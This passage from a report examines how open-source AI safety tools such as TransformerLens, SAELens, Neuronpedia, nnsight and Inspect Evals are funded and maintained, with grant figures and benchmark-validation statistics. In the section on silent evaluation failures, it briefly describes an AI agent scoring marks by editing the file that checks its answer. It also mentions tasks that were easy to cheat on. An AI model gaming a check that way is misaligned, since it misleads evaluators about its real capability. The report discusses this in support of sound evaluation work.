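- The old and new systems will run side by side throughout version 3, so maintainers have to support both.
- Old names for the measuring points still work through a compatibility layer, which Larson says has "a real maintenance cost".
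- At release, the new system had no equivalent for an old option that spread a large model over several graphics chips.
- Support for some newer designs, such as Mamba, was still rough.

Users also have work to do. Version 2 of TransformerLens adjusted a model's weights (the numbers it learned in training) when loading it, to make some analyses easier. According to the migration guide, the new loader leaves the weights unchanged unless the user adds a line of code to request the adjustment. A researcher who forgets that line could get different intermediate numbers without any error message.

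Larson is building a tool that uses Claude to draft adapters. This is a good use of AI because the library's tests can compare an adapter's output with the original model's. If the tool works, contributors will need to know less about the library to add a model, and the maintainer can spend more time on reviewing and on bugs that the tests don't catch.

### The $6,800 grant to SAELens

Nanda also paid a $6,800 request for SAELens and other Decode Research projects in full, enough for a little over two weeks of a developer's time at $150,000 a year. He explains in Manifund's *Support for SAELens and other Decode Research Projects* that he was worried about losing expertise because Curt Tigges, the main member of the group with a research background, had decided to leave. David Chanin was interested in getting involved, and Nanda thought his research experience would complement the engineering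 skills of Johnny Lin, Neuronpedia's founder.

A few thousand dollars can be enough when someone is already willing to do the work, but it can't cover a salary, and a volunteer who takes a full-time job may have to stop.

Nanda's grant list on Manifund includes three earlier grants for research on sparse autoencoders: $55,000 to improve them, $11,000 to understand their features, and $4,000 to train good open ones. These total $70,000, about ten times what he gave to SAELens. He is one of the few donors who fund upkeep, so other donors probably give an even larger share to research. Research grants may also have paid for some SAELens code, since people who improve a method often add their improvements to the library they use.

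Members of the public have donated little. Decode Research accepts donations through its fiscal sponsor, Ashgro, but the donation page, *Decode*, shows only one donor, Chanin himself.

### Neuronpedia has to pay for servers

Neuronpedia's developers pay for the servers it runs on, and each visitor who tests a feature uses some of that computing power. If the money stopped, the website would go offline. SAELens is a library that runs on its users' computers, so an old copy would still work for a while.

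Lin's early request on Manifund put the cost at $250,000 a year. His monthly figures give the following yearly amounts.

| Expense | Cost per year |
|---|---|
| Taxes | $90,000 |
| Lin's living costs | $60,000–$84,000 |
| Servers and databases | $36,000–$60,000 |
| Contractors and other help | $36,000 |

Servers and databases made up 14 to 24 percent of the $250,000. Neuronpedia then covered only GPT-2 Small, an old model that can run without a graphics chip. Lin warned that even a larger version of GPT-2 would need much more expensive hardware. He did all the programming, design and support himself, working more than 70 hours a week.

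Lin had already built a working Neuronpedia site when it received its first grant from a Manifund regrantor, for $2,500. The regrantor, Austin Chen, estimated that the same work would have cost $10,000 to $20,000 on the open market. Lin also received $25,000 from another source. This money had all run out by 9 February 2024, and he began paying for the site himself. The Long-Term Future Fund later gave him a grant, but his public updates don't give its amount or starting date, so it is unclear how long he covered the costs.

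Larger sums followed. *Compositionality and Ambiguity*, a funding request by Clarke, Bhatnagar and Bloom from about two years ago, mentions more than $500,000 for projects connected with Joseph Bloom through Decode Research and Neuronpedia. Bloom co-founded Decode Research and wrote SAELens. That would have covered two years of Neuronpedia's early budget, but some of the money may have gone to research.

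In *Neuronpedia is Now Open Source*, Lin (2025) thanks three funders: the Long-Term Future Fund, the Survival and Flourishing Fund, and AISTOF, a fund for AI safety projects. Lin doesn't give amounts or end dates for their funding, and Neuronpedia has no public budget for 2026.

One grant paid only for computing. Decode Research wanted to create 40 million feature pages for Gemma Scope, Google DeepMind's collection of sparse autoencoders, and had finished about 20 percent when it applied. The team told Manifund that all the money would go to producing the pages and their explanations. Under the strict rule, this is new development because it adds material to the site. The grant left no money for keeping the pages online afterwards.

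In March 2025 Lin published Neuronpedia's code and more than four terabytes of data, covering 11 models and over 50 million explanations. His team had paused most other major changes for two months to prepare the release. Anyone can now run a copy, so if Neuronpedia ran out of money, another group could restore much of it. That group would still need money for servers and someone who understood the code.

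### Four years of public money for nnsight

The US National Science Foundation has funded similar infrastructure on a much larger scale, announcing $9 million in 2024 for Northeastern University to build the National Deep Inference Fabric (NDIF). The largest open models need more computing power than most university groups have, so NDIF runs them on shared machines. Researchers use nnsight, the project's free library, to specify which numbers inside the model to record or change, and NDIF runs the experiment and returns the results.

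The agreement runs from 1 May 2024 to 30 April 2028, according to HigherGov's *National Deep Inference Fabric for Very Large Language Models*. It covers the shared computing service, the nnsight library, and training for researchers and students across the country. The $9 million averages $2.25 million a year, nine times Neuronpedia's early budget. The published figures don't show how much goes to nnsight.

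The length of the agreement matters as much as the amount. A developer at Northeastern can plan several years of releases, while Meyer had to ask donors for two months of funding at a time. But NSF commits the money in stages. It first committed $1.6 million and had raised that to $6.2 million by August 2025, which left about $2.8 million of the announced total uncommitted.

NDIF also had advantages that TransformerLens lacked. A university applied for the grant, and the project offered academics access to the internals of very large models, which they didn't have before. NDIF says its computers belong to another NSF-funded project, so the team didn't have to build its own computing centre. An independent engineer who wanted to keep a popular library working would have had a much weaker application.

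Open Philanthropy, a safety funder, gave Northeastern University $1,095,017 in 2024 for interpretability research on large language models, about seven times the known payments for TransformerLens. Some of the money may have helped nnsight, but the grant's title mentions only research.

NSF and Northeastern don't appear to have announced what will happen to NDIF after April 2028. The nnsight library could continue without this shared service because it also runs on researchers' own computers, but NDIF would still need machines and staff. NSF's PESOSE programme could replace at most a third of NDIF's current average funding, and isn't meant for routine running costs. Without a successor grant, NDIF's users could face the same gap as TransformerLens users, but four years later and with a service that is more expensive to maintain.

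### Do the tools go out of date with the method?

A funder might hesitate to promise any of these projects several years of support, because sparse autoencoders have lost some of their appeal. In March 2025 Google DeepMind's interpretability team, which Nanda leads, gave them a lower priority after a simpler method did better at detecting harmful requests. Bloom has compared sparse autoencoders to a microscope that researchers are still perfecting and says they can't always tell a real structure from a scratch on the lens. In their funding request, he and his colleagues wanted to find out whether some features make sense only in groups. If so, separate pages for each feature could be misleading.

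Nanda still funded SAELens later that year. A method that disappoints for one purpose can be useful for another. He also praised Decode Research for providing infrastructure to the whole field, so his grant was not only about supporting one method.

Public usage figures don't show whether researchers are leaving these tools. In November 2025, SAELens had about 1,000 stars and 196 forks (copies made by other developers) on Decode Research's GitHub page. People rarely remove a star when they stop using a program, so the total can keep rising while the number of users falls. Similarly, many of the 500 repositories that relied on TransformerLens may be finished projects. A count of recent papers that used each tool would be more informative, and a funder could ask for one when a grant comes up for renewal.

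SAELens is more likely than TransformerLens to go out of date because it mainly serves one method, sparse autoencoders. If researchers abandoned that method, a few weeks of work a year might be enough to keep old results reproducible.

Neuronpedia has changed direction twice since it started in 2023 as a reference for single neurons. It then included a game in which players wrote more than 10,000 explanations of what each neuron responded to, half of which scored better than GPT-4's. In early 2024 Lin and Bloom closed the game and turned to sparse autoencoders. Its menu now also includes Circuit Tracer, which follows how features affect one another, and Assistant Axis, a tool for studying how closely a model keeps to its usual assistant character.

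Circuit Tracer uses close relatives of sparse autoencoders, so part of the older work carried over. The website, its database and its developers' experience were useful for every method. Neuronpedia was therefore worth funding in 2023, even though single neurons turned out to be the wrong thing to study.

If Lin's funders had paid only to keep existing functions working, Neuronpedia would have remained a game about GPT-2's neurons. A sensible grant for tools like these would pay for fixing bugs, answering users and running servers, and leave perhaps a third of the developer's time for supporting new models and methods.

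## Paying for evaluation software: Inspect and Inspect Evals

Evaluation software has a government customer, which interpretability libraries mostly lack. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) tests new AI models, so its staff lose working time whenever a shared test breaks. In January 2025 it began paying contractors to repair such tests, but by that autumn the contractors had money for less than half the staff they had asked for. They turned to some of the same small donors who had helped TransformerLens a few months earlier.

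### A framework and a collection of tests

UK AISI released the evaluation framework Inspect in May 2024. Inspect Evals is a collection of benchmarks that run on it. The names are easy to confuse, but Jay Bailey, technical lead of Inspect Evals, pointed out in a forum comment that the two projects have different teams.

In its documentation, UK AISI credits Inspect jointly to itself and Meridian Labs, the nonprofit that took over Petri. More than 240 people have contributed code to Inspect, according to UK AISI's *Releasing AISI’s Engineering Playbook*. Neither organisation appears to publish what it spends on Inspect.

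Much more is public about Inspect Evals. UK AISI started it with Arcadia Impact, a London nonprofit, and the Vector Institute, a Canadian AI research centre. Before that, many organisations wrote their own private versions of the same benchmarks. Allaire writes in *Announcing Inspect Evals* that this led to duplicated work and a lack of peer review. The collection grew from dozens of benchmarks in November 2024 to more than 90 by September 2025.

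Its users include UK AISI, its American counterpart CAISI, the research institute RAND, and METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI agents can do. Some of them run a familiar benchmark before a large testing exercise just to check that their equipment works. CAISI based its version of Cybench, a set of hacking tasks, on a copy from Inspect Evals, so a mistake in one shared file could affect both governments' tests.

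### Why a published benchmark stops working

The code that runs a benchmark depends on other people's software, so it can break even if the benchmark's questions stay the same for years. Some evaluations stopped working entirely when Hugging Face software moved to version 4.0.0, according to the maintainers' funding request on Manifund. SciKnowEval, a test of scientific knowledge, still can't run on Python 3.13 or 3.14 because one of its dependencies installs only on older versions.

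A large collection makes this harder. Suppose one benchmark needs version 3 of a library and another needs version 4. A researcher who installs both in the usual way gets only one version, so one benchmark breaks. If the maintainers let every benchmark use the newest version, everything may install, but scores from before and after a library update may no longer be comparable.

Silent failures are harder to notice than crashes because the benchmark runs to the end and reports a wrong score. An agent might fail a hacking task because someone configured its tools badly, and the log would still record a failure by the model. This error is dangerous in a safety test because it makes the model look less capable than it is. A score can also be too high if an agent gets marks without doing the task, for example by editing the file that checks its answer.

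Some faults are present from the start but go unnoticed until stronger models expose them. In January 2026, METR changed the definitions of 40 of its 170 tasks and removed another 15. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) explains that these tasks generally had confusing descriptions, were easy to cheat on, or had scoring errors.

Tests of agents also need sandboxes, which must be secure, work on many different computers and sometimes run in the hundreds at once. Few researchers build sandboxes to that standard for a paper, so an institute that wants to use a benchmark on an unreleased model two years later has to find out what still works. Eight government testers who answered a call for feedback in September 2025 described many such problems. Users did not trust the existing code, so they repeated each other's checks, which the shared collection was partly meant to prevent.

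### What the maintainers learned in eight months

Most benchmarks enter the collection when someone rewrites them for Inspect, and the maintainers spend much of their effort checking that the new version measures the same thing as the original. Abbas, Waggoner and Olive (2025), in *Developing and Maintaining an Open-Source Repository of AI Evaluations*, describe how they did this during the project's first eight months.

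The maintainers organised volunteers into five-week groups, each with one manager and five to ten engineers. Each volunteer first wrote a plan covering a benchmark's scope, its scoring and how to verify it. The manager and a second volunteer reviewed the plan before the first volunteer wrote the code, and pairs of volunteers tested each other's work. The maintainers also read logs to check that a strong model or a human could complete the tasks, which catches broken tools that automatic tests miss.

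The last check was to run a leading model on the new version and compare its score with the published one. A difference of more than 5 percent required an investigation. Such differences were fairly common because authors hadn't published their exact settings. When someone later changed the benchmark, the maintainers had to repeat the manual tests.

Contributors ran the whole benchmark when they could afford to. Otherwise they took a random sample, spending at most $100 or covering 10 to 20 percent of the questions.

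Small samples make the 5 percent rule unreliable. If a model's true score is 50 percent, its score on 100 random questions has a standard error of √(0.5 × 0.5 ÷ 100), or 5 percentage points. Even a perfect copy of the evaluation would miss the published score by more than 5 points about a third of the time. Getting that down to one time in 20 takes nearly 400 questions. If each question costs $2 to run, a $100 budget covers only 50 questions.

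Repeating each question helps up to a point. A model can answer the same question differently on different runs, and Abbas and colleagues use a rule from Evan Miller of Anthropic to decide how many runs are enough:

E[σᵢ²] ÷ K ≪ Var(x̄)

Here E[σᵢ²] is the average variation between runs of the same question, K is the number of runs, and Var(x̄) is the variation between questions. Once the left side is much smaller than the right, further runs add little. Suppose the variation between runs is 0.08 and the variation between questions is 0.12. The total is 0.20 with one run, 0.14 with four and 0.128 with ten. Ten runs cost 2.5 times as much as four and reduce the total by only 9 percent, so the money would be better spent on more questions.

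The paper also recommends comparing two models question by question instead of only by their averages. Maintainers could use the same method to check whether an update has changed a benchmark. Suppose a model gets 70 percent of 400 questions right before an update and 66 percent after it. If the maintainer treats the two runs as separate samples, the margin of error on that 4-point drop is 6.5 points, so the drop could easily be chance. But if 24 answers went from right to wrong and eight from wrong to right, comparing question by question shrinks the margin to 2.7 points. The drop is then probably real, and the maintainer should look for the cause.

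UK AISI paid for development and maintenance in this period, while Open Philanthropy paid for coordinating the volunteers. The philanthropic money therefore went mainly to adding benchmarks, and each new benchmark gave the government's contractors more to maintain. Abbas and colleagues end by calling for "sustained, coordinated funding" for evaluation infrastructure.

### Three months on £53,000

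By September 2025, Arcadia Impact had delivered about £110,000 of work under its government contracts, including some related work outside Inspect Evals. It had also paid some contractors from its own budget. Inspect Evals was gaining users and contributors, so Arcadia asked UK AISI to pay for 3.0 full-time equivalents (FTE), up from 1.5, but its capacity for September to November fell to 1.2 FTE. Arcadia attributed this to budget limits at the institute and value-added tax.

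VAT is a 20 percent tax that a British supplier adds to its price and passes on to the Treasury. It costs the supplier nothing if the customer pays it on top of the agreed sum, but Arcadia now had to fit it within the contract's total value. On a fixed total of £60,000, for example, a supplier would hand over £10,000 and keep £50,000, a sixth less than before. In effect, one part of the government was taking back some of what another part had paid for maintenance. In KDE's German contract, the agency seems to have added the tax on top instead.

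Arcadia expected £53,000 from the new contract, but it isn't certain whether that included VAT. If it did, £44,167 was left for the work. Arcadia seems to have been able to spend the full £53,000, because its budget combined that sum with a hoped-for $50,000 grant for a total of £90,000.

| September to November 2025 | Contract only | With the bridge grant |
|---|---|---|
| UK AISI contract | £53,000 | £53,000 |
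| Bridge grant of $50,000 | – | about £37,000 |
| Total | £53,000 | about £90,000 |
| Staff | 1.2 FTE | about 3.0 FTE |

These figures imply that 70 percent more money would pay for two and a half times as many people. This may be because the 1.2 counts only software engineers, while the 3.0 also includes the part-time manager. The whole team's planned hours do add up to about three full-time jobs. On that basis, each full-time post cost about £10,000 a month, or £120,000 a year.

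The maintainers aimed to give a first reply to each proposed change within three days and later replies within 24 hours, and to respond to bug reports within three days. Past data showed that they needed at least 68 hours of engineering time to meet these targets more than 80 percent of the time, but they expected to have fewer than 45. The hours are probably weekly, since 1.2 people working 37.5 hours a week come to exactly 45.

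Even 68 hours was a low estimate, because it left out growth in demand, urgent requests from prominent users who needed help within about a day, and time for preventing faults. Arcadia said that without the extra money it would have to cut either engineers, which would stop most reviews and bug fixes, or the managers who dealt with users and looked for funding.

Three regrantors provided the whole $50,000 in October 2025. Ryan Kidd of the training programme MATS and Neel Nanda gave $20,000 each, and Marius Hobbhahn gave $10,000, according to Manifund's grant list. They paid mostly for what counts as maintenance under the strict rule, although Arcadia also planned to make the benchmarks easier to modify and to run in large numbers.

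Both Nanda and Hobbhahn thought a larger funder should take over. Hobbhahn wrote that the project deserved hundreds of thousands or even millions of dollars, and Nanda agreed, though he noted that evaluations weren't his field. At Arcadia's budget of £90,000 a quarter, the project would cost £360,000 a year, or about $486,000, which fits Hobbhahn's lower figure. That is roughly 0.12 percent of what Coefficient Giving gave to AI safety in 2025.

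The regrantors' support covered one quarter, part of which had already passed. The grant was supposed to give Arcadia time to find several long-term funders, but the people looking for those funders were also answering users, managing engineers and hiring a technical lead.

### Who maintains the collection now?

Inspect Evals is still maintained, and version 0.30.0 came out on 23 November 2026. UK AISI's *Inspect Evals* (2026), the project's introduction for users, names Generality Labs as the current maintainer. Generality Labs is a London nonprofit that builds tools for testing advanced AI. Bailey mentioned in an undated comment that Arcadia's team was restructuring, so the new nonprofit may have come out of that restructuring, but neither document explains the change.

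It is also unclear who pays. The introduction lists UK AISI among the organisations that helped found the project but doesn't name a current funder. Bailey wrote that the institute was paying Arcadia to maintain the collection, and he wasn't due to start until mid-October 2025. The relationship may therefore have continued after that November, but there is no public evidence that it still does.

The maintainers have reduced the work they take on. By May 2026 the collection had more than 120 benchmarks, and the maintainers had concluded that keeping them all in one package was "not sustainable". Inspect Evals' *About the Register* explains that since 8 May, contributors of new benchmarks have had to keep the code in their own repositories and send Inspect Evals only a short file with its location. The existing benchmarks remain in the package.

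The register avoids dependency conflicts because users install each new benchmark separately. It also lets authors share benchmarks without waiting for a long review. The maintainers still run some quality checks, but they now use most of them to inform users rather than to exclude benchmarks.

But the register shifts the work of upkeep to authors, who have the least reason to do it. Arcadia's 2025 funding request presented the shared collection as an alternative to unmaintained research code in separate repositories. The register lists separate repositories, and these could gradually go unmaintained too. Funders of new benchmarks could help by reserving part of each grant for later repairs. For example, 5 percent of the $547,452 that Open Philanthropy gave Carnegie Mellon University for its benchmark would be about $27,000, enough for two months of a developer's time.

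The maintainers also now accept code changes only from pre-approved contributors. Anyone else who finds a fault has to report it and upload logs that demonstrate it. UK AISI gives no reason on its page, but the policy makes sense for a team short of reviewers, because a log is quicker to check than a stranger's code.

The maintainers use AI agents themselves. The Inspect Evals documentation includes instructions for agents that repair failing tests and search every benchmark for a particular kind of fault. These agents probably help more with crashes than with scores that are wrong but plausible.

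### Anthony Duong's seven months

Anthony Duong has done some of the work on Inspect without an employer or contract to pay for it. He had already helped maintain SAELens and Neuronpedia when he asked for money on Manifund to work on Inspect full-time. He wanted about $15,000 a month, to replace as much of his potential industry income as possible. Hobbhahn gave him $10,000 in August 2025 and another $10,000 in September.

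Hobbhahn had discussed longer-term funding with Duong and meant the second payment to last until that was confirmed. When Duong reported on his progress, it still hadn't been confirmed, and he had worked seven months instead of the planned two, the last five unpaid. Spread over seven months, the $20,000 comes to about $2,900 a month. At the rate he had asked for, the same work would have cost $105,000, so he may have given up as much as $85,000 in pay.

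In that time the maintainers accepted 56 of his proposed changes: 28 to Inspect, 25 to Inspect Evals and three to related tools. Some added functions, such as support for a Google model that operates a computer, and others fixed bugs or dealt with problems that users had reported, so the work was mixed under the strict rule. Meridian Labs later based parts of two packages on his code. The maintainers of Inspect Evals now send people who want to run the coding benchmark SWE-Bench Pro to one of those packages, Inspect Harbor.

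Duong asked for a third $10,000 grant to cover one more month while he looked for long-term funding. Manifund's list of regrants up to June 2026 doesn't include a third grant, though he may have found money elsewhere.

Few developers can afford five months without pay, so this is not evidence that free software will get written without donors' money. Funders also can't learn from the arrangement what the work costs, because he bore most of the cost himself. His case is unusually well documented only because he had asked for money in public and then reported what he did.

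### Two other ways to cover the cost

EleutherAI, a nonprofit research institute, maintains an older framework called the Language Model Evaluation Harness, which includes more than 60 academic benchmarks. EleutherAI's *Language Model Evaluation Harness* (2026) lists NVIDIA and Cohere among the companies that use the framework internally. In December 2025 the maintainers reduced the basic package's dependencies, so that users install the software for running each type of model only if they need it.

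The harness has no public budget of its own, so EleutherAI probably pays for its upkeep mostly from general income. EleutherAI has 15 full- and part-time staff and about a dozen regular volunteers, who also do research and build datasets. Its whole annual budget was under $3 million in early 2025, according to The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *How Philanthropy Built, Lost, and Could Reclaim the A.I. Race* (2025). The money came from the philanthropic funders Open Philanthropy and Omidyar Network and the AI companies Hugging Face and Stability AI.

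EleutherAI has several funders, so it can lose one without having to abandon the harness. But its director has to divide the money between maintaining the harness and doing new research, and outsiders can't see how she divides it. EleutherAI also loses people to AI companies, which have tripled or quadrupled some employees' pay. Some companies that use the harness may contribute code, but neither NVIDIA nor Cohere is among the four funders the Chronicle names.

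METR used to pay for its own complete system, a platform called Vivaria, which it built in 2023 and used to test AI agents. By August 2024 it was considering turning Vivaria into a tool for managing many copies of Inspect, according to METR's *Comparison with Inspect* (2024). It later moved its testing to Inspect. METR's *Vivaria* page now advises new projects to use Inspect and explains that METR is winding down work on new Vivaria features.

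The switch from Vivaria to Inspect took METR a good deal of checking. It ran five models on the same tasks under both systems and compared their "time horizons", the measure METR is known for. A model's time horizon is how long a human expert needs for tasks that the model completes half the time. OpenAI's o3 had a time horizon of 94 minutes under Vivaria and 78 under Inspect, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 went from 122 minutes to 164. These differences are within the wide margins of error, but o3 and GPT-4o scored significantly better under Vivaria when METR compared results task by task. METR suspects that these two models were sensitive to the prompts and other code around them.

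Changing frameworks can therefore change a model's apparent ability even when the tasks stay the same. It can also break a historical series of results. METR re-estimated only 14 of 33 earlier models for its new version, partly because some were no longer available and the oldest would have needed substantial changes to the code that lets them use tools. If Inspect stopped working, its users would face the same problems again, in addition to the cost of new software.

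METR still does some of the work itself. It built Hawk, an open source platform that runs Inspect on rented cloud computers, manages access to models and stores the results. According to METR's *Inspect Hawk*, Inspect provides the tasks, scoring and sandboxes, and Hawk provides the infrastructure for running them reliably in large numbers. METR also contributes code to Inspect, so it supports part of the shared framework with staff time.

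Apollo Research, another testing organisation, replaced its private framework with Inspect after a three-month trial. *Apollo is adopting Inspect* says that before the switch, the organisation worried that moving its old tests would take weeks and that outside maintainers might not prioritise the features it needed. An organisation that relies on a shared framework may have to wait for an urgent repair or write it itself, whereas one that owns its framework can assign an engineer the same day.

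Sharing a framework still saves a lot of work overall. If five organisations each employed two engineers to maintain a private framework, they would employ ten in all. If a shared framework needed four engineers, plus half an engineer at each organisation for its own needs, the total would fall to six and a half, saving $525,000 a year at $150,000 per engineer. But the saving depends on someone employing the four shared engineers, and each organisation would prefer that one of the others did.

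### Should governments and labs pay?

The strongest reason for UK AISI and CAISI to pay is that their own staff do worse work without the software. When an evaluation fails silently, a government may misjudge a model shortly before its release. The cost is also small for a government. A year of Inspect Evals at the staffing Arcadia wanted would cost a little over 1 percent of the £27 million Alignment Project that UK AISI runs.

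A government also doesn't sell the models being tested, so its funding raises fewer doubts about influence than a lab's would. Labs could still pay part of the cost, and some have already contributed code to Inspect.

Depending on one public customer is risky, as the Inspect Evals team found in autumn 2025. Demand for the software was rising, and users at UK AISI praised it. But the team's capacity fell for reasons unrelated to the software's usefulness, because the institute had a tight budget and a tax rule changed. The contract covered only three months, which is too short to hire experienced engineers on ordinary terms, and the team consisted largely of part-time contractors in Britain and Australia.

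The customer's needs can also take priority over those of other users. An institute preparing to test an unreleased model will reasonably want its own problems fixed first, while a student with a broken benchmark waits. Government priorities also change, and if UK AISI lost interest in a type of test that academics still used, its contractors would have little paid time to maintain those tests.

That is an argument for adding other payers alongside the government. Suppose UK AISI paid half of the £360,000 a year and six other organisations paid £30,000 each. If the institute withdrew, the remaining £180,000 would still pay for one and a half posts, the same capacity the team had before the cuts. If one of the smaller payers left, the team would lose 8 percent of its income.

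Getting the six to pay is harder because they can download the benchmarks for free, but they might pay for help. Arcadia already set aside some time for prominent users who needed an answer within about a day, and its funding request doesn't mention a separate charge for this. A yearly support contract could guarantee paying organisations answers that quickly, while the code stayed free for everyone. Labs could buy the same contract, as long as it gave them no say in the scoring.
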